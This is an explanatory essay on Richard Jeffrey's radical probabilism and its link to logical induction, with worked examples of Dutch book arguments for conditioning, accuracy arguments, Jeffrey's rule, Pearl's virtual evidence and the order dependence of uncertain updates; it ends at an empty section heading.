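# Radical probabilism and logical induction: rational belief change without conditioning

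## Conditioning, and beliefs that change by thinking

Radical probabilism is a theory of how degrees of belief may reasonably change, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) worked out over more than four decades. On the standard Bayesian account, a person may change them only by learning some fact for certain and then adjusting every other belief by a fixed rule called conditioning. Jeffrey thought that this rule fits a special case, and that reasonable people change their minds in many other ways.

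Logical induction is the younger theory, published in 2016 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in California. It describes how a computer program could hold degrees of belief about mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute, and revise them as it computes. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, argued in a June 2020 talk that the two theories offer more or less the same insight.

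### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, explains it through the price of a ticket. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks $1 is exactly the right price, whether buying or selling, has a credence of 0.1 in life on Mars. If they think one cent is the right price for a $10 ticket on intelligent life there, their credence in that is 0.001. For a ticket that pays $1, the price in dollars equals the credence.

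Some sets of prices are inconsistent. Intelligent life is a kind of life, so the ticket on life pays whenever the ticket on intelligent life does and should not be priced lower. In general, if G implies H, the credence in H must be at least as high as the credence in G. Another law is that if a claim can come true in several incompatible ways, the credence in it must equal the sum of the credences in those ways. Someone who breaks this law puts two different prices on the same goods, so a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For Jeffrey, the fault is the inconsistent valuation itself, and the lost money only illustrates it.

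The conditional credence P(H|E) is the credence in H given E. It is the right price for a ticket that pays $1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and refunds its price if E is false.

One of Jeffrey's puzzles gives an example. A bag holds three coins: an ordinary one, one with two heads and one with two tails. Someone shakes a coin out onto a table. Before looking, what is the right price for a ticket on "this is the two-headed coin", given that a head is showing? Each coin has credence 1/3. The credence that a head is showing is 1/2, since the two-headed coin always shows one, the ordinary coin half the time and the two-tailed coin never. The credence that the coin is two-headed and shows a head is 1/3. The ratio formula then gives the answer:

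P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Tickets also show why the formula holds. The conditional ticket, at 67 cents, pays exactly what two plain tickets pay together. One is worth $1 if the coin is two-headed and shows a head, and costs 33 cents. The other is worth 67 cents if a tail is showing, and costs half of that. The same goods should have the same price, so in general

P(H|E) = P(H and E) + P(H|E) × (1 − P(E)),

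which rearranges into the ratio formula whenever P(E) is above zero. Textbooks often present the formula as the definition of conditional credence. Jeffrey denies that it is one, because a person can judge that a coin, if tossed, is as likely as not to land heads, without having any particular credence that someone will toss it.

All the prices in this argument apply at the same moment, before anyone looks at the coin. Conditioning is a further step. When a person learns E, their old P(H|E) becomes their new credence in H. Someone who sees a head and conditions on it raises their credence that the coin is two-headed from 1/3 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides conditioning into two stages. First the credence in E jumps to 1 without any inference, and then the remaining credences follow by inference from the old conditional ones.

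### What conditioning takes for granted

The philosopher Ian Hacking emphasized the difference between the formula and the rule in 1967. Applying the ratio formula twice yields Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), which Hacking pointed out relates credences that a person has at one time. Suppose someone prices the conditional ticket at 2/3 before looking, sees a head, and then offers the plain ticket on "two-headed" at 1/2. That person may have been consistent at each time, both before and after looking. Faulting the change requires an extra premise, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption.

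Jeffrey states what such a premise must contain in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones. Conditioning on E is the right change exactly when the person is now certain of E, so that Q(E) = 1, and the relevance of E to every other claim is unchanged, so that Q(H|E) = P(H|E) for each H. The proof is that if E is certain, then Q(H) = Q(H|E), which equals P(H|E) by the second condition. The assumption that conditional credences stay the same in this way is called rigidity. In full, it covers credences conditional on the evidence and on its negation, but once the evidence is certain, its negation has credence zero, so only the credences conditional on the evidence matter.

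So Jeffrey had no quarrel with conditioning where its conditions hold. His complaint was that they often do not, and that nothing in the probability laws makes them hold. Demski draws the line in the same place: Bayes' rule is solid as a fact about credences at one time, and the case for also using it to move from one time to another is much weaker. He breaks the doctrine that every rational change of belief is an act of conditioning, for which Jeffrey's name was "dogmatic probabilism", into five assumptions:

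1. A rational person has different beliefs at different times, so a theory of belief needs a credence function for each time.
2. At any one time, the person's credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give a reason to change credences, and each observation is a proposition that the person learns (empiricism).
4. Once the person has observed something, it has credence 1 (dogmatism of perception).
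5. Observing a proposition leaves the credences conditional on it as they were (rigidity).

Radical probabilism keeps the assumptions that beliefs change and that they obey the probability laws at each moment. It no longer requires empiricism, dogmatism of perception or rigidity, though a person's beliefs may still satisfy them. A radical probabilist who becomes certain of E, and whose conditional credences stay the same, still conditions on E.

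Of the three rejected assumptions, certainty and rigidity together produce the formula for conditioning, as Jeffrey's one-line proof shows, and empiricism adds that no other kind of change is ever rational. Giving up only certainty changes rather little. A person might become 80% sure of what a dim light revealed, keep their conditional credences fixed, and take a weighted average of them to get their new credences, which is Jeffrey's rule. Giving up rigidity and empiricism changes much more, because the old credences then no longer determine the new ones, and a change need not begin with an observation. The philosopher Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* adds to Jeffrey's list the denial that there is an ideal, unbiased set of credences from which all learning ought to start.

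### Learning without observing

Most people have no idea what the 87,653rd digit of pi is. For each of the ten possible digits, a sensible person might price a ticket that pays $1 if that digit is correct at ten cents. They could then become sure of the digit by running a short program or, in principle, working it out with pencil and paper. They would need no new facts about the world, only the computation, because the definition of pi already determines the answer. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

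Credences that obey the probability laws don't allow this uncertainty about the digit. The person in the example is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, which together imply that a particular digit is in the 87,653rd place. By the rule for implication, the person's credence in that claim must be at least as high as their credence in the axioms and the definition, which is 1. Their credence in each of the other nine digits must be 0. Ten tickets at ten cents each look fair because the prices add up to a dollar, but the ticket for the correct digit should be priced at a dollar and the other nine at zero.

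Conditioning could not correct them either. If a claim H has credence 1, then P(H and E) equals P(E) for any E, so the ratio formula returns 1 again. Likewise, a claim with credence 0 stays at 0. A believer who obeys the probability laws therefore has nothing to learn about pi, and the theory of conditioning gives no guidance for believers who violate those laws.

A defender of conditioning might answer that calculating is a kind of observing, since the person sees a 7 on the screen and conditions on having seen it. But if the person's credences obey the probability laws, the true digit already has credence 1 before the program runs. Such a person could learn from the screen whether the program works, but only someone whose credences already violate the laws could learn about pi from it.

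A bookmaker who has done the calculation can make a sure profit from the person with the ten equal prices by buying the winning ticket for ten cents. A bookmaker who knows no more about pi than that person cannot, and it seems harsh to call someone inconsistent for failing to foresee the result of a calculation that neither of them has done. Hacking's 1967 work also contains the idea behind a milder standard, under which prices must avoid a sure loss across the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out, even if some of them are in fact impossible. By that standard the ten prices are fine until the calculation is done, though how they should change then is a separate question.

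The digit of pi is an easy case, because a quick calculation ends the uncertainty. P versus NP is harder. It is the open problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A mathematician may be 90% sure that the answer is no, become a little surer after years of failed attempts to find fast methods, and lose some of that confidence when a promising line of proof collapses. These changes look like reasonable responses to thinking, and none ends in certainty. But if the accepted axioms settle the question, the laws of probability require a credence of 0 or 1 all along.

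Jeffrey's coin puzzle is a similar case. A coin shows a head, and the problem is to find the probability that it is two-headed. A common first answer is 1/2, since the coin can only be the ordinary one or the two-headed one. Jeffrey then suggests imagining microscopic labels on the sides. The visible head could be either side of the two-headed coin but only one side of the ordinary coin, which favors 2/3. A person who moves from 1/2 to 2/3 has changed a conditional credence without seeing anything new. This change violates rigidity, but it is plainly an improvement.

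### Conditioning on a proof

The one serious attempt to explain this kind of learning as conditioning, in which Jeffrey took part, began with a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. If a fact E already has credence 1, then P(H|E) = P(H), so conditioning on E cannot raise credence in a theory H. But scientists do count old facts in a theory's favor. The behavior of the tides was already known when Newton explained it by universal gravitation, and the explanation still supported his theory.

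Daniel Garber proposed that what a person learns in such cases is the logical fact that H implies E. The person can be unsure of this, find a derivation, and then condition on "H implies E" as on any other evidence. As Jeffrey reports the result, the discovery supports H exactly when the person thought H more likely to imply E if H is true than if H is false. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.5 in gravitation, and thinks it 80% likely to imply the facts about the tides if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. Finding the derivation should then raise the credence in gravitation to 0.8. An implication can also count against a theory. Jeffrey's example is a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift. One would suspect that the theory implies everything because it is inconsistent.

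Jeffrey doubted that Newton knew the detailed facts about the tides when he framed the theory. He thought it more likely that Newton expected the theory to imply the truth about them, whatever that was. Jeffrey therefore worked with John Etchemendy, David Lewis and Calvin Normore to prove a version of the result that doesn't depend on any particular fact. A person who learns that H implies the truth about some subject should take this as support for H if they were not already sure that H implies nothing false about the subject, and if learning merely that H implies something about it would not lower their confidence in H.

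Garber lets someone with lawful credences be unsure whether H implies E by treating "H implies E" as a sentence whose truth the probability laws leave open. The only constraint on it is a probabilistic form of *modus ponens*, which requires E to be true wherever H and "H implies E" are both true. This works for a finished derivation, but it requires the person to have a sentence ready for the discovery in advance and to end up certain of it. The mathematician whose confidence about P versus NP has drifted over ten years could rarely name such a sentence. Jeffrey's general objection to conditioning, that much of the time we cannot formulate any sentence on which we are prepared to condition, applies to thinking at least as well as to seeing.

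### From Jeffrey's thesis to logical induction

In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey traces his view to an early logical positivism, which led him to study with Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and then with Carl Hempel at Princeton. The main idea, which did not arise from worries about mathematics, seems to go back to the doctoral thesis he completed under Hempel in 1957, and a chapter of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) made it widely known.

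Jeffrey argued against the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain". *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, a biographical article by the philosopher James M. Joyce, reports that Jeffrey often quoted this remark as a foil. Lewis thought that a claim is probable only in the light of evidence, and that merely probable evidence would need further evidence, and so on without end. Jeffrey answered that experience can change a credence directly, for example from 0.05 to 0.55, without first making anything certain. His 1968 essay *Probable knowledge*, reprinted in a 2016 collection, goes further and proposes that the concept of belief take over the roles philosophers had assigned to knowledge.

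The name "radical probabilism" came later. Joyce takes its definition, that "in principle, all knowledge might be merely probable", from a 1988 paper. By 1992 Jeffrey was using the name as a title, in *Radical probabilism (prospectus for a user's manual)*, and his curriculum vitae connects it with *Probability and the Art of Judgment*, a collection of essays from the same year.

Critics have long suspected that a theory this permissive lets people believe whatever they like. Jeffrey compared this worry to a fear that people would wear anything if there were no laws about dress. Wearing chain mail on a city bus is legal, but hardly anyone does it. In *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, Lyle Zynda considers a sharper objection, that one cannot call probabilities subjective and also hold that some probability judgments are better than others, and argues that Jeffrey's view can meet it. The comparison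 with dress is reasonable for people, who have habits of judgment they did not choose, but it doesn't help anyone work out which changes of mind are mistakes.

Demski started instead from logical uncertainty. He wanted a theory of it, found one in logical induction, and recognized in Jeffrey's work the same freedom to say "I've thought about it more and I've changed my mind". Demski says Jeffrey missed this use of his own theory because he "wasn't thinking about logical uncertainty". That seems right about Jeffrey's motives, although Jeffrey did think hard about one instance of logical uncertainty in his 1983 paper.

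Jeffrey relaxed the rules for changing credences but still required credences to obey the probability laws at every moment, and *Subjective Probability* still includes the rule that logically equivalent claims have equal probability. Taken strictly, then, radical probabilism rules out the ten-cent prices on the digits of pi, just as standard Bayesianism does. Logical induction requires credences only to approximate the probability laws at any given time, and they come to satisfy those laws fully in the limit of unending computation. Instead of a rule for updating, it requires that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk when the credences are treated as market prices.

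## What the betting argument for conditioning proves

Hacking's dynamic assumption, the extra premise under which a person is at fault for failing to condition, needs its own argument. The best-known one, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973 with credit to Lewis, uses bets. It is meant to show that anyone who follows an updating rule other than conditioning will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. If it worked without restrictions, people who used the freedom to revise that Jeffrey and Demski defend could be made to lose money.

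### The bets

Suppose a doctor has credence 0.5 that a test will come back positive (E), and credence 0.8 that the patient has an infection (H) if it does. But the doctor plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in the infection after seeing a positive result. A bookie who knows this plan can make three trades:

1. Before the result, the bookie sells the doctor a ticket on H conditional on E for 80 cents. It pays $1 if the test is positive and the patient is infected, and refunds the 80 cents if the test is negative.
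2. Also before the result, the bookie pays the doctor 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is negative.
3. If the test is positive, the bookie buys a plain ticket on H from the doctor for 60 cents.

Every price is fair by the doctor's own credences at the time of the trade. After a positive test the two tickets on H cancel out, because each side owes the other $1 if the patient is infected. That leaves the prices:

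| Trade | Bookie's gain if positive | Bookie's gain if negative |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on H | +80 cents | 0 (refund) |
| Ticket on a negative test | −10 cents | +10 cents |
| Buying back H | −60 cents | no trade |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

Without the second trade, the bookie would make 20 cents on a positive test and nothing on a negative one. The second trade spreads that profit over both outcomes. In general, if the planned credence is below P(H|E) by d, the bookie makes d × P(E) for each $1 ticket. If the planned credence is above P(H|E), the bookie reverses all the trades.

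A Dutch book against people who don't condition would be no reason to condition if people who do were just as exposed. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to follow the rule, since everyone who follows it will die too. Skyrms (1993) explains in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* why conditioning protects people. If a bookie could win something from a person who conditions by trading both before and after the evidence, the bookie could win the same thing by trading only before it. But nobody can make a Dutch book at a single time against credences that obey the probability laws.

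### What the bookie has to know

The bookie needs a list of mutually exclusive things the doctor might learn. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows what happens when the items overlap. In a version of his example, a psychologist's room contains a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and a participant gives each a credence of 1/3. The participant knows that they will learn either just that the object is green or just that it is a sphere. Conditioning on either one raises their credence in the green sphere to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket on the green sphere for 33 cents now and sell it back for 50 cents later, making a sure profit from someone who conditions perfectly.

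One repair is for the participant to condition on the larger fact that they learned "green" rather than "sphere". If the psychologist is equally likely to reveal either feature of a green sphere, the participant's credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3 and the bookie makes nothing. Gallow replies that a person can react to evidence without being able to learn that it was all the evidence they got. The repair seems right whenever the participant can tell which kind of lesson they had, but it still requires a list of possible lessons, which a mathematician thinking about P versus NP could not write.

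The doctor must also become certain of E for the argument to apply. Lewis's proof assumed that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, which excludes a doctor who misreads the result. Michael Rescorla removed that assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). His *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves another theorem for evidence that had credence zero beforehand, where the ratio formula gives no answer. These results extend the argument to more cases of certainty, but they don't show that learning has to end in certainty.

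Finally, the bookie must know before the test what the doctor will do after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this point to Bas van Fraassen. If the doctor might not carry out the plan, the bookie can sometimes make up for this with a side bet that pays off when the doctor deviates, but only if the doctor already has a definite credence that they will make that particular change. The bookie can be fallible in other ways. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that followers of other rules face a sure loss even if nobody has infallible access to their credences, though he leaves open whether this justifies conditioning.

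An example from Gallow shows that any change of mind can look like a sure loss in hindsight, which is why advance knowledge matters. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim buys a ticket on it for 60 cents. New evidence lowers their credence to 0.4, and they buy a ticket against the claim, also for 60 cents. They have spent $1.20 on two tickets that will pay exactly $1 between them. Yet they did nothing wrong, and no bookie could have counted on the profit, because the evidence might have raised their credence instead.

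Colin Howson writes in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* that a rule specified in advance for changing credences can expose a person to a Dutch book, but choosing new credences after learning something cannot, however the person chooses them. Richard Pettigrew's *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) therefore applies the requirement to the plan a person has today, and calls it "Plan Conditionalization". If they expect to learn exactly one item from a known list, then for each item to which they give a credence above zero, they should plan to adopt their present credences conditional on that item if they learn it.

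### Seeing the bets coming

A doctor who knows the plan as well as the bookie does can work out the three trades beforehand. Patrick Maher objected in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) that such a person will foresee the loss and avoid it by refusing the first bets.

Skyrms replied that if the doctor refuses to bet today, the bookie can come back after a positive test and offer 60 cents for a ticket on H, which the doctor will by then think fair. By the doctor's present credences, that ticket will be worth 80 cents after a positive test, so selling it will lose 20 cents on average. Since a positive test has credence 0.5, refusing to bet today has an expected cost of 10 cents, the same as the sure loss from betting. If the bookie adds a tiny premium to each trade, the doctor does slightly better by accepting all three. The threat to come back is credible because a bookie who started with the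 doctor's credences and conditioned would value the ticket at 80 cents and gladly pay 60.

This reply works against anyone who will act on their later credence. The doctor could escape by making a binding promise today not to trade after the test, but that would mean admitting that they don't want the later credence to guide them. I think this is the real force of the argument, and it doesn't depend on bookies existing.

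 The doctor's plan conflicts with the doctor's own present view of how much a positive test would show.

Skyrms agreed with Maher on the larger question. He wrote that Lewis's proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule", and that it is not always worth doing what is needed to avoid a Dutch book. His example is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail toward them. Ulysses could make that later change of belief count as conditioning by becoming certain now that sailing will be safe if he hears the song, but the proof does not imply that he should.

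### Changes that nobody can plan

In Demski's view, the betting argument leaves room for radical probabilism because it applies only to plans. On this reading, the bets show only that people who know how they will update should do so by conditioning, or by Jeffrey's rule if the evidence will leave them uncertain. The argument doesn't rule out a fluid update, Demski's term for a change that violates rigidity, if the person cannot say beforehand what the change will be. For example, someone asked what they would believe after seeing a convincing proof that P equals NP might reasonably answer that they would have to think about it.

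This is plausible for people, but it doesn't seem to hold for a computer program. A deterministic program always follows a rule, since its code and input determine its output. If "unplanned" meant "following no rule", the exemption would never apply to such a program.

But even if there is a rule, the bookie has to know whether the later credence will be below or above 0.8 to decide whether to sell or buy the conditional ticket, and needs some idea of the gap to set the size of the second trade. Suppose a program will spend an hour analyzing the test result before producing a credence. There may be no way to find out that credence except by running the analysis, so publishing the code would not help a bookie who has no more computing time than the program does. A credence is therefore "unplanned" in the relevant sense when nobody in the betting can compute it beforehand.

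The exemption is still only partial. Suppose the exact credence is out of reach but everyone can tell that it will be at most 0.7. The bookie can sell the conditional ticket for 80 cents, pay 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if the test is negative, and, if the test is positive, buy back H for 70 cents or less. The bookie then gains at least 5 cents either way. So a program escapes these three trades only if it cannot predict whether its later credence will be above or below its present conditional credence. With bets on the later credence itself, a bookie could exploit even a predictable average difference between the two.

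A defender of conditioning could answer that a bookie with a faster computer would run the program ahead of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this answer by arguing that a Dutch book reveals a defect in someone's credences because the bets exist, even if finding them would take special knowledge. By that standard, every departure from conditioning that is predictable in principle would be a defect, but so would the ten-cent prices on a digit of pi. Hájek describes the rationality at stake in the classic betting arguments as an ideal for logically omniscient agents rather than for humans. That ideal offers little guidance to a reasoner that has to compute its conclusions.

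Demski's reading is better for such reasoners, but it requires deciding which bookies count. Logical induction, for example, admits only efficiently computable traders. Some further standard of this kind is necessary because the Lewis–Teller bets are easy to escape. Gallow notes that a person who picks new credences at random after learning E also escapes them, though this is clearly a bad way to reason.

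### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers prefer to defend conditioning without bets. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) score credences by their "epistemic utility", which depends on the credences and on what is true. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating rule that maximizes the expected score.

One common way to measure accuracy is to penalize a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. By the doctor's present credences, the expected penalty for holding 0.6 after a positive test is

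0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20.

For 0.8 it is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16,

and no other credence does better.

This argument also concerns plans, because it compares rules before the evidence arrives, using today's credences as weights. Once the doctor has a credence of 0.6, the same calculation with the new weights favors staying there, with an expected penalty of 0.24 against 0.28 for moving to 0.8. To conclude that people should condition, and not only plan to, we therefore need another premise, that people should carry out the plan that looked best to them earlier.

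Briggs and Pettigrew don't use expected scores in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. They argue that if someone plans to do anything other than condition, a different combination of present credences and plan would be more accurate overall, whatever turns out to be true. This is a stronger objection to the doctor, but it is still an objection to credences and a plan taken together.

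The expected-accuracy calculation also cannot correct the conditional credences that go into it. In Jeffrey's coin puzzle, someone who starts with the common answer of 1/2 will calculate that 1/2 is the most accurate credence to plan on. With the correct weight of 2/3, the expected penalty is 0.25 for holding 1/2 and about 0.22 for holding 2/3. Imagining labels on the sides of the coins improves the person's accuracy by changing the weights, which no plan to condition would have done. Chloé de Canson, in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues more generally that nobody can justify conditioning as a rule of inference independently of the credences it starts from. This gives someone who has not finished thinking a good reason not to commit to updating their current credences by conditioning.

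## Updating on uncertain evidence: Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

The doctor in the betting argument read a test result and became certain of it, but people are often less sure of what they see. Suppose a chemist dips red litmus paper, which alkaline solutions turn blue, into a beaker and glances at the strip in bad light. Before looking, the chemist had credence 0.9 that the solution is alkaline (H) if the strip has turned blue (E), and 0.2 if it has not, since some strips are stale. The glance leaves the chemist 70% sure that the strip is blue.

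Conditioning gives no answer here, because the chemist has not become certain of E or of its negation. Jeffrey's rule takes the average of the two old conditional credences, weighted by c, the new credence in E:

new P(H) = c × P(H|E) + (1 − c) × P(H|not-E) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

With c = 1 this is ordinary conditioning on E. If the bad light leaves more than two possibilities open, for instance that a tablecloth is green, blue or violet, the average runs over all of them, weighted by their new credences, which sum to 1. A list of possibilities of which exactly one is true is called a partition.

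Jeffrey called his rule "probability kinematics", and it has uses outside philosophy. *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics* (2025) traces AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, back to the rule. The evidence in such an update is a set of revised probabilities over a partition, rather than an event observed with certainty.

### When rigidity holds

The rule follows from the probability laws and rigidity. The laws require the chemist's new credence in H to be the average of the new conditional credences in H given E and given not-E, weighted by the new credences in E and not-E. Rigidity says that the conditional credences haven't changed, so the chemist can use the old ones. The rule is therefore right whenever rigidity holds, and the chemist mainly has to judge whether the glance changed P(H|E) or P(H|not-E).

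The glance left the chemist's conditional credences unchanged if it bears on the solution only through the color of the strip, because the chemist then learned nothing about what the color indicates. Suppose instead that the blue patch also had a ragged edge, like spilled ink. The chemist may still be 70% sure that the strip is blue, but now think that the solution is only 50% likely to be alkaline if the strip is blue. The new credence in H should then be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. Applying Jeffrey's rule with the old conditional credences would give 0.69, which is far too high.

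Yablo (2026) discusses failures of this kind in *Fine-Grained Evidence*. A person who learns that E is true can also change their view of how it came to be true. Yablo proposes generalizing Jeffrey's rule so that one experience can alter both the credence in E and the credences in the different ways E could be true. For the litmus strip, a simpler repair is to use a finer partition: blue from the solution, blue from ink, and not blue. Given any one of these, the ragged edge provides no further evidence about alkalinity, so rigidity holds again.

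That repair works for people who can tell what else the experience affected. It helps less when thinking changes a conditional credence directly, as when someone imagines labels on the sides of Jeffrey's coins. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* allows that such changes can be basic, meaning that they can't be analyzed as conditioning on some fact. Rigidity can also fail because a change in one belief gives a person reason to revise a conditional belief. Bradley concludes that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are tools in an "art of judgment", not valid rules of inference.

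The goal of accuracy doesn't imply rigidity either. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the norm that people should minimize the inaccuracy of their credences. They show that Jeffrey's rule violates this norm unless one assumes rigidity separately, and that without that assumption the norm leads to a different rule.

### Two glimpses in either order

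Conditioning on two facts gives the same result in either order, but updating twice by Jeffrey's rule usually doesn't. Ann and Bob tend to go to parties together, and a host has credence 0.4 that both have come, 0.4 that neither has, and 0.1 for each coming alone. The host glimpses someone who might be Bob and raises the credence that Bob is there to 0.6, then glimpses someone who might be Ann and raises the credence that Ann is there to 0.6.

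| | Both | Only Ann | Only Bob | Neither | Ann there | Bob there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Set Bob to 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Then set Ann to 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.291 | 0.600 | 0.623 |

If the host sets Ann to 0.6 first and Bob second, the final credences are 0.623 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob. When the glimpse of Bob comes first, it raises the credence in Ann from 0.5 to 0.56, because the two tend to come together, so setting Ann to 0.6 afterward is a smaller step than it would be from 0.5. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two applications of Jeffrey's rule give the same result in either order exactly when neither, applied first, would change the credences that the other sets.

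The effect is largest when both pieces of evidence concern the same claim. A host who sets the credence in Bob to 0.8 after one glimpse and to 0.6 after another ends at 0.6, regardless of the first glimpse. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the later evidence as "overwriting" the earlier, and advises care in using Jeffrey's rule when two pieces of uncertain evidence conflict.

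In his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended a different way to record such evidence, called virtual evidence. It specifies a likelihood ratio rather than the credence the host should end up with. The ratio compares how probable the experience would be if Bob were there with how probable it would be if he were not. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* says that virtual evidence stands for the outcome of an ineffable learning experience. The host doesn't need a sentence describing the glimpse. Only the ratio matters, so 3:2 and 60:40 are the same evidence.

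The host applies a 3:2 ratio in favor of Bob by multiplying the credence in every possibility that includes Bob by 3 and in every other possibility by 2, then rescaling so that the credences add up to 1. This raises the credence in Bob from 0.5 to 0.6, as before. But a 3:2 ratio for Ann then raises the credence in her from 0.56 to 0.656, and Bob's also ends at 0.656. The order of the two updates doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

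Each of these steps is still an application of Jeffrey's rule, because multiplying the credence in every possibility that includes Bob by the same number leaves the credences conditional on his presence unchanged. The difference is whether the person holds fixed the final credence or the strength of the evidence when the starting credence changes. Suppose an assistant reports "70%" to someone whose credence in E is 0.2. If the report gives the credence E should now have, Jeffrey's rule sets it to 0.7. If it means that what the assistant saw favors E by 7:3, the new credence is about 0.37. Jacobs's *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* describes Jeffrey's method as correcting a person's beliefs and Pearl's as improving them. Neither method is wrong in general, but a report is of little use if it doesn't make clear which one to apply.

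Ratios are also convenient for combining opinions. In an example of Demski's, a metallurgist's tests favor a human origin for an old artifact over an alien one by 4:1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favors an alien origin by 2:1. Someone who began with odds of 3:1 for a human origin can multiply by 4 and divide by 2 to get 6:1, without knowing anything about metallurgy. The two opinions must be independent. If the anthropologist had read the metallurgist's results first, some of the evidence would count twice. Pearl thought that people find this kind of independence easier to judge in practice than whether rigidity holds. Demski also suggests using virtual evidence as feedback to a machine.

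### Whether order dependence is a fault

In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces the worry about order to two principles. The first, which Wagner accepts, is that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs. The second, which Wagner calls "profoundly mistaken", is that learning the same thing means ending with the same credences in the partition. Carnap had already explained the mistake in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The host's final 0.6 for Ann reflects everything the host knows, including the earlier glimpse of Bob, so it doesn't measure what the glimpse of Ann contributed.

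Jeffrey looked for a description of evidence that would make the order of updates irrelevant, and in 1988 he proposed recording the ratio of the new credence to the old one. Wagner found that this doesn't quite work, as the party example shows. Going from 0.56 to 0.6 multiplies the credence that Ann is there by about 1.071, and the credence that she isn't by about 0.909. If the host applies these ratios at the start, when both credences are 0.5, the results are 0.536 and 0.455, which add up to only 0.99. Some ratios cannot be applied at all, because doubling a credence above one half, for example, would give a number greater than 1. When Jeffrey learned of the error, he repaired it by rescaling at each step, but he never discussed it in print.

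Odds have no such ceiling. Hartry Field had shown in 1978 that the order of updates makes no difference if people record evidence by how much it multiplies the odds between possibilities. Jeffrey used a simpler, equivalent form in a paper with Hendrickson from about the same time as his mistaken proposal. For a partition into two possibilities, the multiplier is Pearl's likelihood ratio. The host's glimpse of Bob multiplied the odds by 1.5, but the later glimpse of Ann multiplied her odds by only about 1.18, from 0.56/0.44 to 0.6/0.4.

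These figures also support philosophers who see no fault in Jeffrey's rule. Bradley thinks most of the concern comes from confusing an experience with its effect on a person's mind. In his example, a teacher finds an unsigned essay and is 90% sure, from the handwriting, that a certain student wrote it. The teacher then hears a message from the student, who doubts they can hand in their essay soon, and drops to 30%. If the message had come first, the teacher might have gone to 10% and then risen to 30% on finding the essay. The teacher ends at 30% in either order, and nobody would expect the teacher to go to 30% on the message and then to 90% on the essay.

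Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, made a similar defense. Swapping the two numbers in a Jeffrey sequence does not simply reverse the order of the experiences behind them. A glimpse that raises the credence in Ann from 0.5 to 0.6 must be clearer than one that raises it from 0.56 to 0.6, so the two calculations describe different experiences.

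Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that Lange's account saves Jeffrey's rule but makes its inputs defective and different in kind from the inputs to conditioning. Cassell argues that Jeffrey's framework is therefore at fault, either because its inputs don't commute or because it has the wrong kind of inputs.

Lange and Bradley seem right that nobody reasons badly by following the rule in these cases. But Cassell's objection still matters in practice, because the host cannot pass "0.6 for Ann" on to another guest as evidence. That number already reflects the host's own beliefs and the glimpse of Bob. The host can pass on a likelihood ratio instead, as long as the other guest hasn't already counted the same glimpse.

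### Is something certain underneath?

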